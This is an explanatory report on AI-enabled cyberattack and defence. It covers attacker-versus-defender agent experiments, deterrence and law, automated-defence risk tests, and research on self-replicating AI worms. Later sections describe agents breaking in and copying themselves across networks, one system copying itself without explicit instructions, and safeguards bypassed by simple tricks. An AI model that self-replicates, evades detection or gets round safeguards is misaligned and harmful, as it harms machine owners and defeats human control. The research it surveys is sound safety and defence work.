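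Attackers who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on such devices stayed for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they found the intruder they would have lost the records of about the first 300 days, including the break-in. Companies can keep logs for longer and send copies from these devices to a central store, but Mandiant's cases suggest that many don't.

Mandiant doesn't consider AI the direct cause of the breaches it saw in 2025, so these figures mostly describe the work of people. An operator could, however, tell an AI agent to stay on unmonitored devices. The fast, noisy attacks of 2026 don't show whether agents can follow such an instruction for months without being detected.

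### A contest between AI attackers and AI defenders

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested AI attackers against AI defenders in "capture the flag" (CTF) hacking competitions in *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (2025). Two teams each received a copy of the same vulnerable machine and had fifteen minutes to break into the other's copy while protecting their own. Teams gained points for capturing flags and lost points if the services on their own machine stopped working.

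Each team had two agents running Claude Sonnet 4, one to attack and one to defend. The defending agent had full control of its own machine, while the attacking agent started with only the address of the other team's machine. The 23 matches produced 46 attacks and 46 defences.

| What counted as success | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: got into the other team's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
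| Defence: repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defence: repaired a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defence: did both and kept the other team out | 7 | 15.2% |

If repairing one flaw counts as success, the defenders succeeded almost twice as often as the attackers. A gap that large would appear only about 2% of the time if there were no real difference. But 14 of the 25 successful defenders let a service fail at some point. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote log-in. If defenders must also keep every service running to succeed, their success rate falls slightly below the attackers', and chance could easily explain the difference.

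This makes sense because a defender can always stop an attack by shutting down the service under attack. The wholesaler could switch off its website, but it would then lose its customers.

However, the result doesn't show that attack and defence were equally strong. There were so few matches that the true difference between the attackers' rate and that of defenders who kept services running could plausibly be anywhere from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. The 15.2% figure also makes defence look weaker than it was. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines (72%), but the strictest measure, which produces the 15.2%, counts only seven of these because on the others the defender had repaired nothing or had let a service fail.

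Few matches ended in a clear victory. Twelve of the 23 were draws, and captured flags decided only three of the others. People had to step in when agents got stuck. Alias Robotics, the company behind the study, makes the agent framework that the study tested, and the paper urges defenders to adopt it.

A contest of this kind leaves out much of what makes defence hard. The defending agent has one machine to protect, knows that an attack is under way and can change anything without asking permission. Its task is also more to find and repair flaws than to notice an intruder, so the results provide little evidence about detection. But the attackers also have no stolen passwords or employees to deceive, and fifteen minutes may be too short for an attack that takes several steps, whereas a real attacker can come back the following week.

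### Larger networks and longer attacks

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) used simulated company networks instead of single machines. The attacker ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender ran on either the same model or a smaller model from Alias Robotics.

One network had six machines and was modelled on Equifax's. Without a defender, the attacker took all six flags in about half an hour. When one defending agent protected one of the two web servers, the attacker used the same flaw in the other and took four flags. A single defending agent with administrator rights on every machine kept the attacker out for the full hour and cost less than $3.

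In a network of thirty machines, a similar agent cut the number of flags captured from 20 to none, but it did so by making every server unreachable. The experiment did not penalise this, though the earlier contest's rules would have counted it as a failure to keep services running.

The paper's summary figure for attackers' success rate against defenders, 0–55%, also leaves out the weakest defences. When a defending agent protected only one machine, the attacker still took 60–70% of the flags.

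Two other simulations were more complex and ran for hours. In both, the defender started 30 minutes before the attacker. The first simulated a company network. In 4 hours 11 minutes, the unopposed attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines it found. Against a Claude defender, it took over six machines in 12 hours 9 minutes, but still gained control of the company's accounts. The defender had changed everyone's passwords but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker used these to log in and found a new administrator password in the records of the defender's commands.

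The smaller model noticed the attacker on this network after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Claude. The early detection didn't help, because the model changed none of the important passwords and eventually locked itself out of its own computer. The attacker took over 11 machines, as many as when there was no defender.

The second simulation covered a healthcare provider and a government agency. The Claude defender noticed the attack in 32 minutes and had contained it by 48 minutes, and the attacker took over no machines. The attacker also failed against the smaller model, which watched the wrong part of the network, mostly because the passwords were strong and the servers limited repeated log-in attempts. Those ordinary precautions might have been enough in both runs, so fast detection may not have been what protected the machines in the Claude run.

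Each defender faced the attacker only once in each of these two simulations, so luck may have affected the results. The 30-minute head start also matters, and *Synthetic APTs* (2026), which measures how long an AI defender takes to notice AI attackers, gives its defender the same one. A real company has months before an attack to change its factory passwords, so the simulated defender's advantage was that it used the time it had.

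### What AI has added to monitoring

Many of the figures on AI in everyday monitoring come from companies that sell it. Microsoft's own evaluation, *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026), reports that over 120 days, customers who gave feedback judged 80.1% of its agent's alerts correct. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't show how many intrusions the agent missed or whether anyone stopped an attack sooner.

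*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compares automated responders with human operators in 134 runs of a simulated attack, counting both the harm from the attack and the disruption that the defence caused. The agent that limited the attacker's harm most also caused the most disruption. A variant that disrupted less got the best overall score among the automated responders. The human operators were best at ignoring false alerts, which kept their combined harm and disruption low.

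The clearest gain in a real incident came after the attack had ended, when Hugging Face used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events. This took hours, and Hugging Face says it would usually take days. With faster analysis, defenders can find out sooner which passwords to replace and whether the intruder has left a way back in.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the logs, and the stolen passwords in them, inside the company. The company now advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

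## What each side is allowed to do

The safeguards that got in the way of Hugging Face's investigators exist to stop attackers. Laws against hacking likewise make attacks riskier and more expensive, but they also limit how defenders may respond. The argument that the balance would hold includes the first effect but not the second.

Defenders benefit from being able to operate legally. A plumbing-parts wholesaler can advertise for a security specialist, hire testers to break into its systems, warn other firms about an attack and sue a supplier who cheats it. A ransomware gang has to recruit, buy and sell in secret, and it can't take anyone to court.

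### The cost of possible arrest

The rule that an attack pays when its expected yield exceeds its cost (p × Y > C) leaves out the risk of punishment. Let a be the chance that an attempt leads to the attacker's arrest, and F the loss that arrest would mean to the attacker, expressed in money. The attack then pays only when

p × Y > C + a × F

In the earlier example, attacking the wholesaler brought in $200 on average and cost $50 in computing. Suppose the attacker would pay $1 million to stay out of prison. If one attempt in 5,000 leads to arrest, the expected cost of arrest, a × F, is $200. This raises the total cost to $250, so the attack loses money on average. When the same attack required $5,000 of labour, the labour cost alone deterred it. The threat of arrest therefore matters more once AI has made the work cheap, provided that attackers actually face arrest.

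Sanctions freeze a person's assets and forbid others to do business with them. A victim who pays a sanctioned gang may therefore be breaking the law, which makes payment less likely. Mandiant reported in 2022 that hackers linked to Evil Corp, a Russian gang under American sanctions, had switched to another gang's ransomware, probably so that victims would still pay. The sanctions evidently hurt the hackers, but they found a way to limit the damage. Governments still use sanctions, and ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* mentions new British and European ones over destructive cyber operations, some of them against people in Russia.

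### What takedowns have achieved

In a takedown, police seize the servers or web addresses that criminals use. Some of the best measurements of takedowns concern "booter" services, which for a small fee flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Booters resemble directed hacking tools in that they let people with little skill carry out an attack, although flooding a website is not an intrusion.

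Police in several countries seized dozens of web addresses belonging to booters, services that sell denial-of-service attacks, in December 2022 and more in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the services in the first wave came back, typically within a day, but with 80–90% fewer visitors. The first wave cut such attacks worldwide by 20–40% for about six weeks, and the second had little effect. Police still use the method, and the US Justice Department took down another booter, NightmareStresser, in September 2026.

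Ransomware gangs are a closer comparison. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners seized the servers of LockBit, then one of the largest. They later named its alleged leader, a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev. In May 2024 the agency said LockBit's average monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. That figure comes from the agency that ran the operation, and it covers only one gang, whose members could join others.

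Total ransomware payments fell by 35% in 2024, according to Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency. It also found that attacks increased in the second half of the year while payments fell. The takedown may have helped reduce what criminals earned without reducing how often they attacked. Better backups and a growing refusal to pay could also explain part of the fall.

All but the last of these takedowns came before ARTEX. AI agents could help a gang rebuild its servers and software faster, which would shorten any interruption. They would do less to restore the trust of customers and partners who fear the police have read their messages.

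### Attackers whom the police can't reach

Khoroshev faces American charges, but Russia does not extradite its citizens. For someone in his position, *a* in the formula is close to zero as long as he stays in Russia and keeps the government's favour. A state employee who hacks a foreign ministry on orders may not be breaking any law in his own country. Charges can keep such people from travelling and sanctions can freeze money they hold abroad, but neither stops them from attacking again.

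This is a serious gap in the argument that the law favours defenders, because many of the best-documented ARTEX campaigns involve groups that investigators link to China. The threat of arrest most deters criminals who live in, or want to visit, countries whose police cooperate.

Governments therefore also try to disrupt attackers directly. In September 2026 the FBI published a new strategy, with the stated mission to "impose cost on cyber adversaries" (quoted in Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*). According to CyberScoop's *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*, the strategy includes tools for remotely watching and disrupting state and criminal hackers when ordinary investigation won't work, with a court's permission or other legal authority. Much of the strategy continues existing practice. The directed hacking tools of 2026 give such operations good targets, since a single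 ARTEX server was behind attacks on organisations in at least 14 countries.

### Fewer people to catch

A directed hacking tool may also make arrests less of a deterrent, because one person can do the work of several. For instance, Salesforce's *Spy vs. Spy at Machine Speed* reports that a person only started the operation in the ransomware case Sysdig reported.

In a hypothetical example, a gang of ten and one person with an AI tool each attempt 1,000 intrusions a year. Each of the eleven people has a 5% chance of arrest in a year and would pay $1 million to avoid being arrested, so the expected cost of arrest is $50,000 per person per year.

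| | Gang of ten | One person with a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that police arrest anyone in a year | 40% | 5% |
| Attempts prevented if they arrest one person | 100 | 1,000 |
| Attempts prevented in an average year | 50 | 50 |
| Expected cost of arrest per attempt | $500 | $50 |

The police are much less likely to arrest anyone in the second case, but each arrest prevents ten times as many attempts, so the average number prevented is the same. But the deterrent is only a tenth as strong. If the gang attacks the wholesaler, it faces $500 in expected punishment for $200 in expected income. The person with the tool spends $50 on computing, faces $50 in expected punishment, and makes a profit. In this case, AI has lowered a × F as well as C.

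The comparison leaves out what people reveal about each other. A gang member may inform on the rest, quarrel with them or leak their messages, so one arrest can lead to several more. Replacing members with an AI tool removes some of these leads.

It also assumes that the risk of arrest depends on how long someone works as a criminal, not on how many attacks they make. If each attack leaves new clues, someone who makes ten times as many attacks also runs a higher risk. AI tools leave more clues, such as accounts with AI companies and detailed records of every command. Several attackers in 2026 left such records where anyone could read them. A thief also still needs someone to buy the data or launder the ransom, so the police can trace those payments even though they may have fewer hackers to look for.

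### The ban on hacking back

Suppose the wholesaler finds out which server holds its stolen customer files. Breaking in to delete them would be a crime, because the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the British Computer Misuse Act forbid unauthorised access to computers, with no exception for victims.

There are good reasons for the ban. Attackers usually work through other people's machines, often over ordinary home connections, so a company that struck back could easily hit households. It could also disrupt a police investigation or mistakenly attack a foreign government's computers. AI would speed up a counterattack, but it wouldn't make the right target easier to identify.

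But the ban also means attackers have less to fear from their victims. Tabarrok's explanation for a stable balance was that every attacker is also a defender and must protect its own computers. If victims may not attack those computers, the threat to attackers has to come from governments and other criminals.

Defenders have legal alternatives to breaking into an attacker's systems. They can put decoys on their own networks, give evidence to the police, and ask a court to transfer a web address used in an attack, as Microsoft has often done. These take longer than breaking in, and an attacker with access for three hours may have finished before a judge reads the request. Britain is also discussing a larger role for companies. RUSI's *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (2026), a collection from a British defence think tank, has a chapter on legal ways to expand the country's offensive operations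 through the private sector. A company acting for a government under its supervision raises fewer objections than a victim deciding alone whom to attack.

### When the defender causes the outage

Defenders may do almost anything to their own systems, but they suffer the harm when a change goes wrong. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to its security software, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and Delta, one of the largest, sued CrowdStrike for its losses.

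This risk is central to Dave Chismon's argument in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Attackers, by contrast, face largely technical problems and get a clear signal when they succeed.

Defenders often get no such signal, as Martin explains in his account of the post. If an agent blocks a connection and no break-in follows, the block may have stopped an attack, or there may never have been one. Defensive actions also affect live systems. A patch can disable remote access for staff, and a new firewall rule can stop part of the business from working. Chismon writes that some board members would see little difference between such disruption and an attack, except that "the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone".

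The experiments with AI defenders support him, since several of the agents disrupted services they were supposed to protect.

He overstates the contrast between the two sides, however. Some defensive work gives a clear signal. A company can install a patch on a copy of its website, run the exploit again, and check whether customers can still place orders. Attackers also have problems that aren't technical, such as finding partners they can trust. And failure does some attackers serious harm, since a spy whose failed attempt alerts a ministry may lose years of work.

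Much of what Chismon describes is a matter of management, not law. In *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, Heaton (2026) applies the argument to smaller firms. He lists obstacles such as finding the money to replace an old server or getting a firewall change approved when nobody knows what it might break. No AI product removes these obstacles, but he says a director could settle some of them in an afternoon. Defenders who want to act faster may gain more from deciding in advance who can approve which changes than from buying another tool.

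### Five tests for letting AI act

Chismon's five tests for automating a defensive action are reach (how much it affects), impact (how much harm it could do), criticality, predictability and reversibility.

If the wholesaler's AI agent suspects that an intruder controls a salesperson's laptop, it could cut the laptop off from the network or change a rule on the company's firewall, which allows or blocks connections between the company and the internet.

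| Test | Cutting off one laptop | Changing a company-wide firewall rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One employee | Sixty employees, customers and suppliers |
| Impact | The employee loses a few hours' work | Orders or payments may stop |
| Criticality | Usually low, unless the laptop does a special job | High, because everything depends on the connection |
| Predictability | High, since the laptop simply goes offline | Low, if nobody knows which programs use the blocked connection |
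| Reversibility | Someone can reconnect it in minutes | Someone can restore the rule, but lost orders may not come back |

By all five tests, the laptop is a good candidate for automatic action and the firewall rule is not. The firewall change could also be harder to reverse than it looks, because if the new rule blocks the administrator's own remote connection, someone has to go to the office to undo it.

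An agent can justify cutting off a laptop on a weak suspicion, but not making a costly firewall change, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the alert has a 10% chance of being real, and either action would prevent a $50,000 loss if it is. The expected benefit of acting is $5,000. Cutting off the laptop costs about $100 in lost work, so the agent should do it even though it will be wrong nine times out of ten. If the firewall change costs $20,000 in lost business, it makes sense only when the alert has at least a 40% chance of being real. A person could spend ten minutes finding out more before making that change.

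The wholesaler might decide differently about a laptop that controls the warehouse machinery, because that laptop fails the test of criticality. The tests also have to allow for an attacker who knows how the agent reacts. Disconnecting one laptop does little harm, but an intruder who could trigger false alarms on every laptop at once could make the agent shut the company down. The wholesaler should therefore limit how many machines the agent may disconnect before a person steps in.

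The ARTEX attack on the Dutch institute took 12 minutes, and several ConnectWise intrusions took just under three hours to reach privileged access. Three hours is enough for a person to approve an important change if someone is on duty, but 12 minutes is enough only if the defender's AI agent has already taken the small, reversible steps by itself. Salesforce, which sells AI agents, argues that defenders must deploy them because AI intrusions happen "in milliseconds", too fast for people, but the recorded attacks were not that fast.

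Chismon recommends starting with low-risk work, such as having AI summarise threat reports for human analysts. Heaton reports that the NCSC also favours tasks on a limited set of systems, where someone could easily undo a mistake. This is sensible, but it means defenders will at first automate the work that does least to stop a fast intrusion.

Patching is harder to classify. Colleen Ferranti of the FBI said at a security conference covered by CyberScoop that organisations can no longer patch just once a quarter and should patch continuously, according to risk. Each extra patch could cause an outage, so following her advice would create more of the decisions that Chismon wants people to answer for. The five tests suggest that a company could let software patch ordinary laptops automatically, a few at a time, and still require a person to approve patches to the accounting program.

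### Britain's Cyber Shield

The NCSC and its parent agency, GCHQ, which intercepts foreign communications, hope to go well beyond summaries with Cyber Shield. Under the plan, which the NCSC published in July 2026, "red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against attacks in real time, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*.

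Each organisation would keep control of the agents on its own systems, which avoids much of the legal difficulty. An electricity company can authorise an agent to change the company's network, but the government would need another legal basis to change it without the company's consent. The agents would also need to comply with regulations, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*.

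The plan has six main functions. They range from automated scanning of British networks for weaknesses, which already exists in some form, to fully autonomous repair, which doesn't exist yet. CPO Magazine reports that the system would automate nationwide responses, such as blocking web addresses and networks known to be malicious. By Chismon's tests, such a block has the greatest possible reach. Blocking a newly registered address that only criminals use would do little harm if it went wrong, but blocking a network that thousands of legitimate companies share could cause the kind of outage he warns about.

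Testing would begin with government and critical industries, and the NCSC would then look for versions that companies could sell more widely. The wholesaler would therefore be among the last to benefit directly, although it would gain if its electricity supply and bank became safer. The NCSC's July plan gave no dates, but Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that GCHQ's director wants the system working within five years. In October the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its published list of research problems.

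Many organisations also lack the foundations for autonomous defence. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports the NCSC's view that attacks are more likely to succeed because many organisations don't follow its existing guidance. Jason Bilnoski of the FBI told CyberScoop that the measures that would have prevented past attacks will also prevent those of the next 18 months. In November, Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, wrote that AI intrusion tools were fast and worked at scale, but that the flaws they found were unsophisticated and well understood. For the next few years, most organisations' safety will depend more on whether they install updates and protect their log-ins than on autonomous defence.

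### The rules of AI companies

AI companies also impose limits. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, ban accounts that break the rules, and restrict some of their strongest models to vetted users, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. These limits apply to both attackers and defenders but affect them differently.

Refusals are the least precise, because a request to analyse malicious software looks much the same whoever sends it. Fiddler AI, which sells software for supervising AI systems, reports in *Why AI Defense Has to Become Autonomous* that models refuse security questions 2.7 times as often when the user claims to be an authorised defender. Without the underlying refusal rates, that could mean a rise from 1% to 2.7%, which would be a nuisance, or from 20% to 54%, which would make a model nearly useless in an emergency. Perhaps attackers often make the same claim, so models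 have learned to associate it with misuse.

A refusal can also harm a defender more than an attacker, because an investigator with an intruder in the network can't wait a day, as an attacker planning a campaign can. But refusals did hinder some participants in RAND's trial, and they are probably most harmful to beginners who depend on a chatbot for every step.

Account bans are based on what a user does over time, so they can distinguish attackers from defenders better than refusals of single requests can. A ban interrupts an attack only if the company notices in time. Even if it notices too late, the company may have payment details and conversation records that can help the police identify the attacker.

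Checks on users let an AI company give a hospital's security team more help than it gives a stranger. But the checks favour organisations with the staff and reputation to pass them. The wholesaler is unlikely to apply for special access before an attack and would have no time to apply during one. It could still benefit if the firm that monitors its network has been approved for access.

These limits don't apply to anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers, including attackers and defenders such as Hugging Face. A company's rules can therefore keep its strongest capabilities from attackers only until open-weight models catch up, which has recently taken about six to seven months in cybersecurity. After that, the rules still affect people who prefer the company's models because they are easier to use, including many careless criminals and most ordinary defenders.

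## How an agent that spreads by itself differs

With a directed hacking tool, the number of attacks depends on how many operators there are and how many targets each can handle. Suppose ten operators each try 20 targets a week and 5% of attempts succeed. They make 10 intrusions a week, or 100 in ten weeks. To double that, they need ten more operators or a tool that lets each handle twice as many targets.

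A self-propagating agent attacks from every machine it captures. Its growth depends on R, the average number of new machines that each infected machine goes on to infect. Epidemiologists use the same measure for diseases. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a machine infects R others in its first week and none after that. An agent that starts on one machine has then reached this many machines after t weeks:

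1 + R + R² + … + R^t

| Weeks | Ten operators (intrusions) | Agent with R = 2 (machines) | Agent with R = 0.8 (machines, on average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 50 | 63 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,047 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 200 | 2,097,151 | 5.0 |

With R = 2, the agent is behind the operators for four weeks and then far ahead. With R = 0.8, each generation is smaller than the one before, and the agent dies out after reaching an average of five machines, which is 1/(1 − R). The operators' column isn't strictly comparable, because one intrusion can cover a company's whole network, but it still grows by the same amount every week.

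The last row also requires two million vulnerable machines that the agent can reach. As the agent spreads, more of its attempts hit machines that it already controls or that their owners have patched. Once those make up half of the machines that were vulnerable at the start, an R of 2 has fallen to 1 and the outbreak stops accelerating.

R is roughly the number of machines that each copy attacks before someone removes it, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If each copy attacks 40 machines and each attempt has a 5% chance of success, R is 2. If better security cuts that chance to 2%, R falls to 0.8. Over ten weeks, the same improvement would reduce the operators' total from 100 intrusions to 40, but it would reduce the agent's total from 2,047 machines to about five. Conversely, an AI model that is moderately better at breaking in could turn an agent that dies out into one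 that spreads widely.

### What stopped WannaCry

Worms spread without an operator long before AI. In May 2017, the ransomware worm WannaCry used a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. Each infected machine searched for others with the same flaw, and the worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days, including many in Britain's National Health Service.

WannaCry could have done much more damage. Each copy first tried to contact a web address that did not exist, and stopped if it got an answer. A security researcher registered the address to track the worm and accidentally switched it off. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, say this happened after seven hours. They put the damage at about $1 billion, well below the more than $4 billion that Murphy and Stone report, so these estimates are rough. They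 think a worst-case version of WannaCry or of NotPetya, another worm that year, could have caused around $100 billion in damage.

Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, and any machine that had it was safe from the worm's exploit. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of exploits, so defenders know what to repair once they have examined one copy.

Worms like these are rare because they need what Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit, one that works on widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control, and spreads without anyone clicking on anything. Individual hackers regularly launched large worms between 1998 and 2005, but better security has since made that much harder. The exploits behind WannaCry and NotPetya came from the US National Security Agency. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked them in April 2017, and both worms appeared within three months.

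AI could remove this obstacle in two ways. It could help a person write an elite exploit for a conventional worm, which would carry no AI model and could spread within hours. Alternatively, the worm could contain an AI agent that works out a different way into each machine, using ordinary flaws.

Halstead and Righetti studied the first possibility by asking a small group of security experts and forecasters (17 to 21 in each round) what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit within three months. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The median expert expected AI to reach that level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. The participants answered before Anthropic announced Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

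The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3, which arrived in September 2026, has some of Mythos's abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete exploits by itself, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's maker, but an American government centre also judged the model very capable in cybersecurity. Building an elite exploit is harder than building exploits in general, so it is unclear whether the survey's condition has been met.

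### Copying without breaking in

An agent that spreads has to break into a new machine, set up a working copy of itself there, and have that copy do the same. The early experiments tested only the copying.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that 11 of 32 AI systems copied themselves when researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai prompted them to. It also describes cases in which a system copied itself without explicit instructions. In an earlier Fudan test of two models, one succeeded in 50% of attempts and the other in 90%. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a forum post about that test, notes that the copies ran on a separate file system and that the research had statistical gaps.

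In 2025 UK AISI tested seven leading models on a set of tasks called RepliBench, with more reassuring results. The models were good at obtaining computing power, for instance by renting it online, but struggled to set up copies on new computers and keep access to them. None could do every part of the process. The two results are consistent because the Fudan tests required much less. A system that can copy itself only to places it already has access to can't spread through other people's computers.

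*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) added a break-in to self-replication. Agents built at the research group Palisade had to find a flaw in a website, steal credentials, and install a model on the victim's server, along with the agent's own software and instructions. Euronews (2026) reports that the researchers had planted the flaws. It also reports that the study was said to be the first known demonstration of autonomous self-replication, but this is true only if the break-in counts as part of self-replication.

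Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model running on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, up from 6% for Opus 4. A commentator quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* says this rise took 12 months.

However, Opus installed Qwen rather than itself, because Anthropic does not release the files that make up Opus. The next attack in the chain would therefore have Qwen's success rate. If each copy made one attempt with a 33% chance of success, R would be 0.33 and the chain would soon end. If each copy attacked four different machines, R would be 1.3 and the agent could spread, provided that every target had a flaw as easy to exploit as the planted ones.

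### The Toronto worm

The most complete experiment so far comes from the University of Toronto's CleverHans lab and its partners. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm around an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre chip. They released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows systems and simulated internet-connected devices. Each machine had at least one flaw of a kind that attackers exploit in real companies, such as outdated software or a factory password. The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, and nobody directed the worm after its release.

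| Stage | Average number out of 33 machines |
|---|---|
| The worm correctly identified the flaw | 31.3 |
| It gained administrator rights | 23.1 |
| It started a working copy of itself | 20.4 |

The paper says the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. Of the machines on which the worm had identified the flaw, it exploited 73.8%.

Only 44% of single attempts gained administrator rights, and two-thirds of the failures came from faulty code rather than a bad plan. The worm made up for this by running many copies. When one copy failed on a difficult machine, another later tried a different approach, and all the copies shared the passwords they found.

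The worm also exploited flaws published in April and May 2026, after its model's training had ended, by looking up public information about them. It succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. This removes much of the protection that defenders had against WannaCry, because after they patch one flaw, the worm can look for another on the same machine and look up new flaws as people publish them.

The network was an easy target. It had no antivirus software or active firewall, every machine could reach every other, and every machine had at least one flaw. A worm on a real network would spend much of its time trying machines it couldn't enter. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also withheld details that would help someone build such a worm.

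To run several trials at once, the researchers gave all the worm's copies a shared pool of chips, so in the main experiment the worm did not have to install its model on captured machines. They tested installation separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. They warn that the worm may spread more slowly than they measured if the attacker starts with a single chip.

The number of captured machines at first grew roughly linearly rather than doubling. A network of 33 machines has room for only about five doublings, and the machines that were easy to capture ran out. The experiment therefore doesn't provide a value of R for the internet, but it does show that an AI worm can keep spreading for several generations (up to seven in these runs).

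### Television boxes and a forecast

The Toronto worm's model needs a chip that few homes or small firms own. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be only months away from spreading without one, across cheap devices such as smart ovens and television boxes.

For one test, the researchers bought 15 Android television boxes at about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), so they divided it among all 15. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese account of the work, reports that the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day, roughly the length of a short book. The test shows that such devices can run a model, but the researchers divided up and installed it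 themselves, so it doesn't show that an agent could capture the devices.

The boxes also shared one local network. Few homes have 15 of them, and boxes in different homes would have to exchange data over slower connections. Still, large numbers of devices could make up for low speed. 华尔街见闻 mentions Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices at its peak, mostly television boxes and cheap routers. Two million devices would form about 133,000 groups of 15, which at the measured speed would produce about 52,000 tokens a second in total. The article gives 80,000 and compares that to the output of 40 high-end AI chips.

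In a second test, a model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine unfamiliar types of device. This is hard for a conventional worm because each type needs different software.

In the third test, an agent had to find the machines on a simulated network of eight, copy itself to each, and set up a working AI model there. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model to complete every step. Smaller models managed some of the steps but couldn't combine them. When earlier copies left notes for later ones, their success rate on the setup step rose from 45% to as much as 84%.

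According to 华尔街见闻, GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rather than a copy of itself. If so, the installed model would have been less capable of spreading further. Palisade's test with Opus had the same weakness.

Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, wrote on X that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". He pointed out that Anthropic's own software had started the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password. The second objection is weak, since a criminal would give the same instructions. The third is stronger, because the programs didn't have to break in. Their chance of getting into each machine was close to 100% by design, so the test provides little evidence about R. Zhou and Freeman call their tests simplified.

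They also forecast that models of up to 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a study from November, gives a rough idea of how close small models are, although it involved no break-ins. The researchers asked models to write a program that could copy itself and whose copies could do the same. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. All eighteen small models that the researchers ran on their own computers failed.

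### What limits such agents now

No public report up to early December 2026 describes a self-propagating agent spreading outside a laboratory. Such an agent could exist unrecognised, but the known prototypes would be easy to notice and have other weaknesses.

Computing power is the main constraint. Only five of the 33 machines in the Toronto network counted as having a suitable chip, and the copies on the rest had to send their requests to those five. If such a worm got into the plumbing-parts wholesaler, there would probably be no suitable chip for it to use. Every copy there would depend on a connection to captured machines elsewhere, and a firewall that blocked unknown connections would stop the copies from planning. Organisations with many AI chips, such as universities and cloud companies, are much more useful to the worm, so they have a particular duty to protect those chips.

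The model's size is a related problem. WannaCry took up a few megabytes, while a capable open-weight model takes up at least several gigabytes. Copying that much to an office computer takes time and may attract attention.

The Toronto worm was also slow. It needed hundreds of answers from its model for each target and took about five days to reach half the network. If it entered the wholesaler's network at 22:00 on a Friday and nobody looked at the alerts until 08:00 on Monday, it would by then have captured about a quarter of the machines, assuming it spread at its average pace. A person would still have time to save the rest, which was rarely true of worms that spread in minutes. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect an agent on cheap devices to double only every few days. Faster chips and more efficient models will shorten these times.

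The worm also behaved in ways that monitoring software can recognise. It connected regularly to its other copies, added its own log-in keys to the machines it captured, and tried the same passwords on one machine after another. But Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no way to hide, and they warn that a criminal could use the same AI model to work out how to avoid detection.

Differences between machines protected many networks from older worms, because an exploit for one version of Windows might fail on another and would not work on a router. These differences still slow AI agents down. The Toronto worm succeeded less often against websites and Windows systems than against familiar Linux services. But it got into all three, so variety now protects networks less than it did in 2017.

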